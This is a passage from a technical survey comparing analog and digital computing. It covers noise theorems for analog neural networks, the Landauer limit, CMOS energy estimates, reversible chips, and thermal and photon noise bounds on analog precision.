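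Siegelmann and Sontag then allowed any real number as a weight:

| Weights | What the network can decide with unlimited time | What it can decide in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Integers | What a machine with a fixed, finite memory can decide | The same |
| Rational numbers | What a Turing machine can decide | What a Turing machine can decide in polynomial time |
| Real numbers | Every yes-or-no question about strings of bits | What a Turing machine can decide in polynomial time with a free, fairly short crib sheet for each input length |

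The last row includes the halting problem, which no Turing machine can solve. If we number all computer programs, we can define a real-valued weight between 0 and 1 whose k-th binary digit is 1 if the k-th program halts and 0 if it does not. To determine whether the 100th program halts, the network shifts the weight's digits until it reaches the 100th and reads it.

Two numbers that differ only in their 100th binary digit are 2⁻¹⁰⁰ apart, so if the weight is a voltage between 0 and 1 volt, the circuit has to control it to within about 8 × 10⁻³¹ volts. Adding a single electron to a capacitor of one picofarad, a typical size for a small circuit component, changes its voltage by about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ volts, which is 2 × 10²³ times too large. A hundred answers would not even fill a table with one answer for every string of up to six bits, which has 126 entries.

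The logician Martin Davis objected in *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004) that the network produces non-computable answers only because it was given a non-computable number as one of its weights. A Turing machine with that number's digits written on its tape would produce the same answers, so the advantage comes from the number rather than the analog hardware.

Even if nature supplied such a number, perhaps as a physical constant or through learning, nobody could confirm it, because any finite list of correct answers is also consistent with a computable weight. Siegelmann and Sontag showed that the number of digits that can affect the result grows only in proportion to the number of steps the network runs. For a run of any given length, a digital machine can therefore get the same answer by storing finitely many digits of each weight.

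### What noise leaves

In *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations* (1998), Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen consider any analog machine that works in separate steps and whose internal quantities stay within a bounded range. After each step, noise shifts these quantities at random. The noise must have a reasonably smooth probability density, as it did in every concrete case they examined. The machine answers yes or no and must be right with a probability that exceeds ½ by some fixed margin. Its other parameters can be arbitrary real numbers, and it may run for any length of time.

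Under these conditions, the machine can recognise only regular languages, the sets of strings that a device with a fixed, finite memory can recognise by reading them from left to right. For example, the strings with an even number of ones form a regular language, because one bit of memory is enough to keep track. A device with finite memory cannot recognise the strings with as many ones as zeros, because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit. The result holds however small the noise is, so noise of this kind rules out both the halting table and the unlimited memory of the rational network.

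A voltage between 0 and 1 volt shows why. If noise can move it by up to 0.01 volts either way, at most about 50 levels are far enough apart never to be confused. The proof uses a similar argument about probability distributions. Two internal states that lead to nearly the same distribution after noise also lead to nearly the same later behaviour, and a bounded space has room for only finitely many states whose distributions clearly differ.

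Maass and Orponen found that how far noise moves a value does not reliably indicate how much harm it does. Noise that turns x into a value very close to −x can move it a long way, yet it seems to do less harm than noise that moves x anywhere within a moderate distance, because the machine can undo a change of sign but cannot recover lost detail. They also note that their framework covers the Blum-Shub-Smale machine with minor adjustments.

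A finite memory can still be very large. A circuit with 1,000 voltages, each with 50 distinguishable levels, has about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ distinguishable states. A laptop also has a finite memory, so by this measure it too recognises only regular languages. The theorem therefore removes the argument that noisy analog machines can compute more than real digital ones, but it doesn't make them useless or even inferior. Conversely, Maass and Orponen prove that for every regular language there is some level of bounded noise at which a recurrent analog network still recognises the language without errors.

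Noise also limits how much a network can learn to tell apart. The usual measure is the VC-dimension, the largest number of inputs for which adjusting the network's weights can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. For the noisy networks Maass and Orponen studied in which signals only travel forwards, the VC-dimension has an upper limit that does not depend on the network's size beyond its first hidden layer. Without noise, more precise weights could keep raising the VC-dimension. The limits they calculate are very large, so they do not constrain practical networks.

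That positive result assumes bounded noise, which never moves a value by more than a set amount. Electronic noise is usually closer to Gaussian noise, in which large disturbances are extremely rare but always possible. Maass and Sontag (1999) show in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that with Gaussian noise, or any other kind that can reach a large enough part of the machine's range, a recurrent network of fixed size can recognise a language only if the language consists of finitely many individual strings together with all strings that have one of finitely many endings. Such a network can recognise the strings that end in 0 but not the strings that begin with 0, whatever architecture, weights and noise strength its designer chooses.

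The reason is that noise erases the effect of earlier symbols. At every step, there is a probability of at least c that noise puts the network in a state unrelated to its previous one. The influence of the first symbol is therefore multiplied by at most 1 − c at each step. If c is 0.01, less than 1% of that influence is left after 500 steps, and on a long enough string the network can do almost no better than guess what the first symbol was.

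This is less of a problem for analog hardware than it sounds, because c can be tiny. Gaussian noise can also flip a digital memory cell. If the threshold is ten standard deviations away from the stored voltage and the noise changes a billion times per second, a flip occurs about once in four million years. In theory such a cell will eventually lose its data, but this takes too long to matter in practice. An analog value without thresholds has no such margin, so every disturbance changes it a little.

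Maass and Sontag also show how to make networks without feedback robust against this noise. They start from a network of units that each output one of two values and multiply all its weights and thresholds by a large factor. This pushes each unit's total input so far from its threshold that the analog units behave almost like digital ones, and noise rarely changes the result. The noisy network then gives nearly the right output with any desired probability below 1, and needs no extra units.

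Sontag thus helped to prove both the theorem about unlimited power and one of the theorems showing that noise removes it. Siegelmann later worked on noise too, and *On Probabilistic Analog Automata*, which she wrote with Ben-Hur and Roitershtein, gives general conditions under which noisy machines can recognise only regular languages, or only the smaller class that Gaussian noise leaves. They contrast these machines with noise-free networks with real weights, which can recognise languages that no Turing machine can. The two sets of results are compatible because they assume different hardware, and only the noisy machines resemble something an engineer could build.

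The loss of long memory matters less for AI such as language models than for a network that keeps everything in analog form. At each step, a language model passes signals through a fixed number of layers and then outputs a token, which digital memory can store without drift. Noise can still make the model choose a wrong token, which stays in the text, but small analog errors need not accumulate from one token to the next.

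### Continuous time and the differential analyzer

The noise theorems cover machines that work in separate steps, but Bush's differential analyzer ran continuously. In 1941 Claude Shannon described mathematically what an idealised version of it can do. The quantities in this idealised machine follow differential equations of the form y′ = p(y), where y is a list of numbers, y′ is the rate at which they change and p consists of polynomials. Such a machine might be faster than a digital one because it runs continuously, even if it cannot solve more problems.

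Olivier Bournez, Daniel Graça and Amaury Pouly settled this for yes-or-no questions in *Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations of Polynomial Length* (2017). A digital machine can decide a question in polynomial time exactly when a system of polynomial ordinary differential equations can decide it along a curve of polynomial length. The coefficients must be rational or similarly easy to compute, because otherwise someone could again hide a table of answers in them.

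Computation is measured by the length of the curve the system traces, because time alone is too easy to shorten. Suppose a system needs a million seconds to reach its answer. One can add a quantity w that starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own value, and multiply all the other rates by w. The new system is still polynomial and passes through the same states, but it reaches the answer in about 14 seconds. By then w has grown to about a million. If w is a voltage that started at 1 volt, the machine now needs about a million volts. The curve's length includes the change in w, so speeding up the system this way does not make the curve shorter.

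The equivalence ignores polynomial factors. It rules out an analog machine of this kind that solves in a thousand steps what takes every digital machine 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, but it doesn't determine whether an analog machine could be a thousand times faster than a digital one or use a thousandth of the energy.

### A test case where every digit matters

In a chaotic system, small differences grow rapidly, so analog hardware seems like it should do best there. One of the simplest chaotic systems is the doubling map, which takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole-number part. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.6, then 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 again. In binary, each step shifts the digits one place left and deletes the one that crosses the binary point.

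A digital machine that stores five binary digits and starts from 0.10110 gets 0.01100, 0.11000, 0.10000 and then 0, where it stays. The usual 64-bit floating-point format keeps 53 significant binary digits, so the computed path reaches 0 after about 53 steps from almost any starting value. For almost every starting point, the true path wanders over the whole interval forever and averages ½.

In *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems on Digital Computers* (2019), Bruce Boghosian, Peter Coveney and Hongyan Wang replaced the factor 2 with other numbers and compared the averages that floating-point arithmetic produces with the exact ones. When the factor is an even whole number, the simulated long-run behaviour is completely wrong, as it is for 2. When the factor is not a whole number, the errors can reach about 14%. This is a real defect in standard digital simulation,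 and it is the best concrete evidence for claim 2 that this kind of example offers.

An analog machine follows the true path for a much shorter time. If its starting value is off by 1% of the range, the error doubles with each step and reaches 128% of the range after seven steps, so the machine's value no longer indicates where the true path is. Fresh noise at each step, which this calculation leaves out, adds further error. Reducing the initial error to 0.1% adds only three or four steps. The digital machine gains one step for every bit that its programmer adds, so a thousand bits are enough for nearly a thousand steps. If the starting value is a fraction such as 1/3, a program that stores the whole numbers 1 and 3 can follow the path exactly forever: 1/3, 2/3, 1/3 and so on.

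The analog machine's one advantage over the 53-bit program is that it doesn't get stuck at 0. Noise keeps supplying new digits, so the machine may get the long-run average about right. But a digital program can do this too, by filling the empty last place with a random bit at each step. The values it produces are then exactly the leading digits of a true path that starts from a random real number.

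An analog value with an error of 1% carries between six and seven bits of precision. A digital machine can represent it with eight bits and imitate its noise with random bits. A digital machine can therefore solve any problem that analog hardware with finite precision can solve. However, an analog chip might be faster or use less energy for work that tolerates errors of about 1%.

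## The minimum energy of a digital operation

Claim 3 is that the energy use of digital machines is nearing a limit. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy only for erasing information. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, uses about 250 million times that minimum for a single 16-bit operation. Transistors and wires set a much closer limit, but estimates of the energy efficiency they allow range from less than ten times to a thousand times that of recent chips.

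### Erasing one bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a machine must release heat whenever it erases a bit. A box containing a single gas particle can serve as a one-bit memory. The bit is 0 if the particle is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right half. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0, whatever it was before. Slowly pushing a piston in from the right until it reaches the middle is one way to do this.

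The particle keeps hitting the piston, and its average pressure is kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature in kelvin and V is the volume. Adding up the work as the volume shrinks from V to V/2 gives

W = kT ln 2,

where ln 2 is about 0.693. The particle's average energy depends only on the temperature, so it is the same at the end as at the beginning, and all the work leaves the box as heat. At 300 K, about room temperature, kT is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joule and the Landauer limit is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joule.

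No other procedure can release less heat on average. Erasure reduces the particle's possible positions from two equally likely ones to one, so its entropy falls from k ln 2 to zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2 of entropy, which at temperature T means absorbing at least kT ln 2 of heat.

The limit applies only to operations that lose information. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the input can always be worked out from the output. An AND gate loses information because it outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs.

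Physicists took about fifty years to test Landauer's argument because the heat is so small. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes in detail the first test, published in 2012. The memory was a silica bead two micrometres across, which a laser held in either of two neighbouring wells. To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the barrier between the wells and applied a force so that the bead ended in the right-hand well, wherever it had started. They calculated the heat from the bead's path and the forces on it. Slower erasures released less heat, and the average approached kT ln 2 for long cycles.

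*High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) says that test erased the bit only partially, and reports a second test, using a different kind of trap, in which the average heat also approached the limit. Individual erasures can release less than the limit because heat fluctuates from one run to the next at this scale, as *Memory erasure in small systems* (2008) showed by calculation. An experiment also supports the exception for operations that erase nothing. It moved charge through a resistor without erasing known information and released much less than kT ln 2, according to *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019).

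Colder hardware has a lower limit, but it needs a refrigerator. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) reports on a superconducting memory bit that works at −269 °C, about 4 K, and uses an estimated five times the limit to switch. The limit at 4 K is about 72 times lower than at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator needs about 71 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 K to a room at 300 K. If the estimate refers to the limit at 4 K, the whole system therefore uses at least five times the room-temperature limit, and much more with a real refrigerator.

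### From one bit to one operation

A practical switch needs much more energy than kT ln 2 because heat can flip it. In the simplest model, the chance of an error per switching event is about e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that separates 0 from 1. If E is kT ln 2, the chance is one half. A chip with 10¹¹ transistors that each switch 10⁹ times a second has 10²⁰ chances for an error every second. It would make about 400 errors a second with E at 40 kT, and about one every two weeks at 60 kT. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the practical minimum for reliable logic at about 100 kT, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joule, per switching event.

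One arithmetic operation needs many such events. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate the minimum energy per operation in CMOS, the transistor technology of nearly all digital chips. They consider 4-bit operations, which need the fewest transistors, and add up the energy for switching the transistors and charging the wires between them.

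For the transistors, they start from a published design for a 4-bit multiplier that needs 368 of them, and assume that an optimised version could manage with 300. Typically only about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in any clock cycle, so their lowest figure is 30 switches per operation. Their highest is 3,000, which allows for ten times as many transistors, to control the calculation, and assumes that all of them switch. Earlier estimates of the energy per switch run from roughly 10 to 210 Landauer limits, and Ho and colleagues extend the upper end to about 350. (They print the limit itself as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joule, which is kT without the factor ln 2, but the slip is negligible in a range this wide.)

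A wire stores charge, like a capacitor. Raising it to a voltage V and returning it to zero dissipates an energy of CV² as heat, where C is the wire's capacitance. Wire capacitance has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007, and Ho and colleagues optimistically allow for a tenfold reduction. They estimate the length of wire per transistor from the spacing between transistors, which they assume could shrink much further.

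| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Transistor switches per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F |
| Average length of a charged wire | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

Ho and colleagues also consider leakage, the current that passes through a transistor when it is off. At 10 nanoamperes per transistor, a figure for older designs, a chip with 80 billion transistors would waste 520 watts. Measurements on newer transistors with fin-shaped channels imply about 0.01 watts for the same number, so they leave leakage out of the total.

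Ho and colleagues draw random values from these ranges many times and get a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule. To compare this with the H100's 1.4 × 10¹² FP16 operations per joule, they divide their estimate by 16, assuming that a multiplier with four times as many bits needs sixteen times the energy. The result is about 200 times the H100's efficiency. They give an uncertainty range of 50 to 1,000 times.

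The central estimate is 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ joule per operation, or about 74,000 Landauer limits. With every input at the middle of its range, a switch uses about 60 limits, mostly for reliability, so 300 switches use about 18,000. Charging the wires adds roughly as much again, for a total of about 37,000. The remaining factor of two comes from the uncertainty in the inputs, because in most random draws one of the two energies is well above its middle value and dominates the sum.

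### A much tighter estimate

In *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, Frank and Edwards (2023) are far less optimistic about conventional chips. They find that the semiconductor industry's roadmap has only about a twofold reduction left in the energy of a single logic signal, and that perhaps another fourfold is possible before thermal noise becomes a problem. They expect the energy of a typical signal to reach its minimum, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joule, around 2030. Ho and colleagues allow almost exactly that much for an entire 4-bit operation, so their central estimate requires devices far better than any on the roadmap.

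Voltage is the main obstacle to lowering the energy of an operation. Halving it would cut CV² to a quarter, but at room temperature the current through a transistor can fall by at most a factor of ten for every 60-millivolt drop in voltage. With a supply of 0.6 volts, a transistor's on current can in principle be 10¹⁰ times its off current. At 0.1 volts, the lowest value Ho and colleagues consider, the ratio is at most about 46. Such a transistor leaks heavily, so leaving out leakage is hard to justify at this end of their range. They acknowledge that leakage is negligible only if the voltage stays high enough, and they cite circuit studies that found the best voltage to be about 0.2 volts.

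The two estimates also measure different things, since Frank and Edwards' eightfold limit concerns signals, while Ho and colleagues' figure includes savings from simpler circuits. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every FP16 operation it can perform per clock cycle. Ho and colleagues calculate that even if only a third of these transistors serve FP16, that is about ten times as many as a bare multiplier needs. A more specialised digital chip could therefore save energy with the same kind of transistor, though it could do fewer kinds of work.

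Neural networks may also tolerate a few wrong bits. *Reliable arithmetic circuits using less reliable (sub-digital) logic* (2026) proposes running digital circuits at voltages so low that gates no longer fully restore their signals, and finds that the circuits fail gradually at first. Claim 3 is therefore well supported for the energy of a conventional logic signal, but much less so for the energy of a useful operation.

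### What counts as an operation

Published chip figures are hard to compare with these estimates because manufacturers and researchers count operations differently. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 989 trillion FP16 operations per second at 700 watts, or 0.71 picojoules (0.71 × 10⁻¹² joules) per operation. That figure averages over multiplications and additions, whereas Ho and colleagues' estimate of 300 transistors covers only a multiplication. A real chip also needs an adder, which usually handles numbers with more bits.

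For FP8, Frank and Edwards give the H100's speed as 3,960 trillion operations per second, four times the FP16 figure. Half of that increase comes from using fewer bits. The other half comes from sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips half of the weights because they are zero, and the rating counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. Without sparsity, an FP8 operation uses about 0.35 picojoules. (Frank and Edwards print 0.253, but 700 watts divided by their own speed gives 0.177.)

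On this chip, halving the number of bits halved the energy, whereas Ho and colleagues assume that halving the bits cuts the energy to a quarter. If the chip's pattern held down to FP4, the H100 would manage about 5.7 × 10¹² operations per joule, and the central estimate would be about 800 times better than the H100, instead of 200 times. This fourfold difference comes only from the conversion between formats, since the physical estimate stays the same.

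Chips also perform some useless operations. Matrix units process numbers in fixed blocks and fill any gaps with zeros. Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *TokenJoule* that NVIDIA's older A100 performed up to 64 times as many matrix operations as the model needed when generating text for only a few users at once.

### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

Moving a number takes energy because the chip has to charge the wire along the whole route, which is a few micrometres inside an arithmetic unit but may be several centimetres from memory. At 2 picofarads per centimetre and 0.7 volts, sending a bit one centimetre and returning the wire to zero takes about 1 picojoule. Sending a 16-bit number that far can take 16 picojoules, more than twenty times what an FP16 operation uses on an H100.

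Karfakis and colleagues use published measurements to list the energy of each step on an A100. Some memory is right beside the arithmetic units, which also share a larger cache elsewhere on the chip. Most of a large model's weights are in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips next to the processor.

| Step on an A100 | Energy for a 16-bit number | Equivalent number of FP16 operations |
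|---|---|---|
| One FP16 matrix operation | 0.70 pJ | 1 |
| Reading from memory beside the arithmetic units | 25 pJ | 36 |
| Reading from the shared cache | 75 pJ | 108 |
| Reading from HBM | 210 pJ | 300 |

Karfakis and colleagues used these values, without adjusting them to any AI workload, to predict the energy used by A100 training and inference runs. Compared with measured energy, their predictions had average errors between 3% and 7%.

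When a language model generates a token for one user, the chip reads each weight it needs from HBM and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. Reading the weight takes 210 picojoules and the arithmetic takes 1.4. Operators process many requests together so that each read serves more than one user. If the chip serves 150 users at once, it can read the weight once and use it 150 times, and reading and arithmetic then take about the same energy.

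Published figures for HBM range from about 3.4 to 13 picojoules per bit, mainly because they cover different parts of the data's path. *RPU* (2026) gives 3.44 for the memory stack of HBM3e, a recent generation. In *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured up to 248 watts of memory power on three of NVIDIA's H200 chips, each with a total budget of 700 watts. In a test that read 4.52 terabytes per second, this comes to about 6.9 picojoules per bit, including the memory's idle power. The A100 figure of 13.1 also includes moving data from the edge of the processor to its arithmetic units. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) uses a similar value, 11.7, for the H100.

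Olgun and colleagues also tested 36 chips of the older HBM2 type with different patterns of zeros and ones. The chips drew 29% more current on average when the patterns made the wires inside the memory change voltage more often, which confirms that much of the energy goes into the wires.

The model of Ho and colleagues includes wires within the arithmetic unit but not the movement of data to and from external memory. If memory accounted for 35% of a chip's power, as in the H200 test, and its energy use did not fall, even arithmetic that used no energy would make the chip less than three times as efficient. Designers can shorten the distance data travels by placing memory closer to the arithmetic units or inside them, in both digital and analog chips.

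### Computing without erasing

A digital machine can compute without erasing information or turning all of CV² into heat. Ho and colleagues exclude such machines from their estimate, so their limit applies to conventional CMOS rather than to digital computing in general.

A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs. It leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third if both are 1. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two, and applying the gate again turns it back into 0. A whole program can work the same way by calculating a result, copying it, and then running backwards to reset its intermediate values without erasing information.

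To save energy in practice, the circuit also has to move charge slowly, which engineers call adiabatic switching. Connecting a wire suddenly to a fixed supply wastes half of CV² when the wire charges and the other half when it discharges. If the supply voltage instead rises steadily over a time t, the current is CV/t, and the heat in a resistance R is

(CV/t)² × R × t = CV² × RC/t.

If RC is 10 picoseconds and the rise takes a nanosecond, the heat is 1% of CV². Charging and discharging together lose 2%, and the rest returns to the power supply. The circuit has to be reversible because, as *RENESIS* (2026) explains, the charge has no path back unless the circuit can undo the calculation that put it there.

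An adiabatic operation that takes ten times as long wastes a tenth of the energy, but matching the original output then requires ten times as many circuits. Reversible logic also needs extra gates and wires, and time to run backwards. Designers can't slow the circuit down indefinitely, because a slower operation gives the transistors more time to leak. Total loss is lowest when leakage and switching waste equal amounts of energy. In a preliminary analysis, Frank and Edwards calculated that adiabatic CMOS could do up to nearly 400 times as much switching as conventional CMOS for the same power and chip area, but that figure applies at very low power.

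Comparisons of adiabatic and conventional circuits can overstate how much energy the adiabatic circuits save. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) assumes that every conventional gate switches in every cycle, and acknowledges that the real advantage would be smaller. If only a tenth of the gates switch in each cycle, a conventional circuit uses about a tenth as much energy. A tenfold advantage would then disappear if the adiabatic circuit's energy use per cycle stayed the same.

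*Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) reports that about a dozen research programmes have built adiabatic CMOS test chips and that none has led to a commercial product. The paper attributes this mainly to the inductor, the power-supply component that stores the returned energy, because it loses too much of that energy. It proposes a superconducting inductor, which needs extreme cold. One layer of these inductors would be enough for a small chip that controls a quantum computer, but an AI chip such as NVIDIA's B200 would need hundreds of layers.

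The most advanced recent prototype is Ice River, from the London start-up Vaire Computing. *Startup working on 'reversible computing' chip for AI* (Kahn, May 2025) reported the company's claim that initial tests showed a 50% energy saving. *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, in Science News, reported that in an August 2025 test the chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Michael Frank, who with Edwards wrote the pessimistic estimate for conventional CMOS, now works for Vaire. He described Ice River as the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board power supply that recycles energy.

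A 30% saving is far short of the factor of 50 in the example above. DeBenedictis nevertheless told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* describes Vaire's early silicon as a proof of concept, and t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* reported in September 2026 that further demonstrators still had to follow.

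### The outermost bounds

Quantum mechanics limits how fast any machine can compute, reversible or not. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy takes at least h/(4E) seconds to change into a fully distinguishable state, where h is Planck's constant and E is in joules. At 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joule, the energy of a typical switch in Ho and colleagues' model, this minimum is about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. A transistor takes about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds, or 100,000 times as long.

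Jacob Bekenstein's 1981 bound limits how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold. A device that weighs a kilogram and fits inside a sphere ten centimetres in radius can hold at most about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits, counting all the energy in its mass. That is about 30 orders of magnitude more than an 80-gigabyte memory, which holds 6.4 × 10¹¹ bits. The bound also applies to analog devices, so no voltage or beam of light in such a device could carry the infinitely many digits of an arbitrary real number.

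## The energy cost of precision in an analog signal

Thermal noise limits the precision of an analog signal at energies that matter to chip designers, whereas Bekenstein's bound is too loose to affect any real circuit. Each additional bit of precision requires four times the energy, so an analog machine saves energy only where low precision is enough.

### A voltage on a capacitor

Suppose a circuit stores a number as a voltage on a capacitor. Heat makes the electrons in the circuit move randomly, so the voltage fluctuates. At temperature T, this motion gives the capacitor an average energy of ½kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant. A capacitance C at voltage v stores ½Cv², so the average squared voltage fluctuation is kT/C. At 300 K, the voltage fluctuates by about 2 millivolts on a capacitor of one femtofarad (10⁻¹⁵ farad), and by about 0.06 millivolts on one a thousand times larger.

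To store b bits, the designer divides the range from 0 to V into 2ᵇ steps, each V/2ᵇ wide. Rounding to the nearest step causes an error of up to half a step either way, and the average square of that error is the squared width of a step divided by 12. If the thermal noise is larger than this, it swamps the last bit. The condition is therefore

kT/C ≤ V²/(12 × 2²ᵇ), or CV² ≥ 12kT × 2²ᵇ.

Charging and discharging the capacitor dissipates an energy of CV² as heat, as with the wires in a digital chip. Raising the voltage does not lower the bound, because doubling V allows a capacitor a quarter of the size, which leaves CV² unchanged.

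| Bits | Minimum energy at 300 K | Capacitor needed at 1 volt |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ J | 0.013 femtofarads |
| 8 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ J | 3.3 femtofarads |
| 16 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ J | 210 picofarads |
| 53 | 4 × 10¹² J | 4 trillion farads |

A signal with the precision of a 64-bit floating-point number, shown in the last row, needs at least about a gigawatt-hour, roughly what a large nuclear reactor generates in an hour. At 12 bits, the minimum for one signal is 0.83 picojoules, slightly more than an H100 uses for a whole FP16 operation.

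In *High-Speed Analog-to-Digital Converter Survey*, Lundberg derives the bound in the same way but keeps the thermal noise to a quarter of the rounding error, which replaces the 12 with 48. The choice of margin changes the bound by about as much as one bit of precision does, but the energy still increases fourfold with each added bit.

Storing an exact real number in this way would take unlimited energy. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, call unbounded precision and noise-free constants "unphysical idealizations", although several of them work for anabrid, which makes analog computers. They also report a recent theorem that the memory of a Turing machine corresponds to the precision of the quantities in an analog machine. Eight digital cells can store 8 bits using 800 kT, at the practical minimum of 100 kT each, while storing 8 bits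 as the precision of a single voltage takes about a thousand times as much energy.

### Where the analog and digital costs cross

A digital machine becomes more precise by using more parts. Adding two b-bit numbers takes one small circuit per bit, so the energy grows in proportion to b. A simple multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so its energy grows with b². Going from 8 to 16 bits therefore doubles the energy of a digital addition and quadruples that of a multiplication. Cressman and Sarpeshkar (2026) point out in *The Norton Theorem for Quantum Circuits and Systems* that the same change multiplies the energy of an analog addition by 65,536 if thermal noise limits its precision.

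At low precision, analog circuits use much less energy than digital ones because they add currents without logic gates. In *Analog Versus Digital* (1998), the electrical engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar compared the two and concluded that the most efficient computer combines them and spreads its information over many wires, each with a moderate signal-to-noise ratio. *Analog synthetic biology* (Sarpeshkar, 2014) explains why analog circuits must use more energy than digital ones above some precision. An analog circuit puts all the bits on one wire, which must have extremely little noise if there are many bits. A digital circuit gives each bit its own wire, so the noise on each wire only has to be low enough to tell 0 from 1.

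The crossing point depends heavily on the technology. Sarpeshkar's 2014 example is addition inside a yeast cell, where the signals are numbers of protein molecules. An analog adder needs only two genes that produce the same protein, while a 10-bit digital adder needs 163 logic gates. He calculated that the analog adder uses less power than a digital one at precisions up to nearly 10 bits. When he assumed that a digital 1 takes a tenth as many molecules, the crossing point fell to about 7 bits.

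Ho and colleagues' central estimate for digital chips is 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ joule for a 4-bit operation. If digital energy grows as b², as they assume, it equals the capacitor bound just below 7 bits. Across their uncertainty range, the crossing falls between about 5 and 8 bits. This compares theoretical minimums for one analog signal and one digital operation, so it leaves out most of what a working chip needs.

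Cressman and Sarpeshkar illustrate the mixed approach with a circuit that detects the 4,096th pulse in a series. A single capacitor that gains a little charge with each pulse would need 12 bits of precision. Three capacitors can do the same job with 4 bits each, if each one resets after 16 steps and sends a carry to the next. According to the capacitor bound, their three voltages together need about 1/22,000 of the energy of the 12-bit voltage. But the resets work like digital thresholds, so the design gets its high precision from its digital part.

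### Sharing one readout

With an array of resistors, an analog circuit reads only the total of N products and does not have to measure each one. Agarwal, Quach and colleagues (2016), in *Energy Scaling Advantages of Resistive Memory Crossbar Based Computation*, calculate that thermal noise sets a minimum energy for the whole sum of

4kT × (N²/α²) × S,

where S is the signal-to-noise ratio of the result and α is the strength of the signal that the circuit has to detect, measured in units of the current through one resistor. For N = 1,000 and S = 65,536, which corresponds to 256 levels or 8 bits, the formula gives:

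| What the circuit has to detect | α | Minimum energy per product |
|---|---|---|
| The total, if all inputs and weights are positive | N | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| The total, if positive and negative products partly cancel | √N | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ J |
| A change in any single product | 1 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² J |

If all products are positive, the signal grows faster than the noise, and the energy per product falls as the sum gets longer. Neural networks usually have weights of both signs, so they are closer to the middle row, where the energy per product does not depend on N. Charging the array's wires can take more energy than overcoming the noise. For an array of 1,000 by 1,000 resistors and a less demanding S of 10,000, Agarwal and colleagues found that noise is the limit only at read voltages of about 0.1 volts or less.

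Averaging repeated readings also increases precision, but it uses as much energy as a larger capacitor would for the same gain. Four readings halve the random error, which adds one bit for four times the energy. An operator can at least choose when to use the extra energy. *Dynamic Precision Analog Computing for Neural Networks* (2021) proposes analog hardware whose precision a program can adjust, since some computations in a network tolerate more noise than others. Averaging cannot correct an error that is the same in every reading, such as a wrongly stored weight, and it does little against 1/f noise, which consists mainly of slow fluctuations.

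### Photon noise

Thermal noise hardly affects light, because a single photon at 1.55 micrometres, a wavelength common in fibre optics, carries about 31 kT. The remaining noise comes from random variation in the number of photons. A beam that delivers n photons on average varies by about √n, so its signal-to-noise ratio is n. By the same rounding argument as for the capacitor, b bits of precision need at least 12 × 2²ᵇ photons at full brightness. For 8 bits this is about 790,000 photons, or 10⁻¹³ joule. Each extra bit quadruples the minimum energy, as it does for a voltage, but the minimum for light is about 31 times higher at any given precision.

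Its advantages are that a beam has no wire to charge and one detector can add up many products. *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2018) calculates that a network with inner layers of 100 units needs about 5 to 10 photons per multiplication, while one with inner layers of 1,000 units needs only 0.5 to 1. In both cases each detector receives between 500 and 1,000 photons, enough for roughly 3 bits by the formula above.

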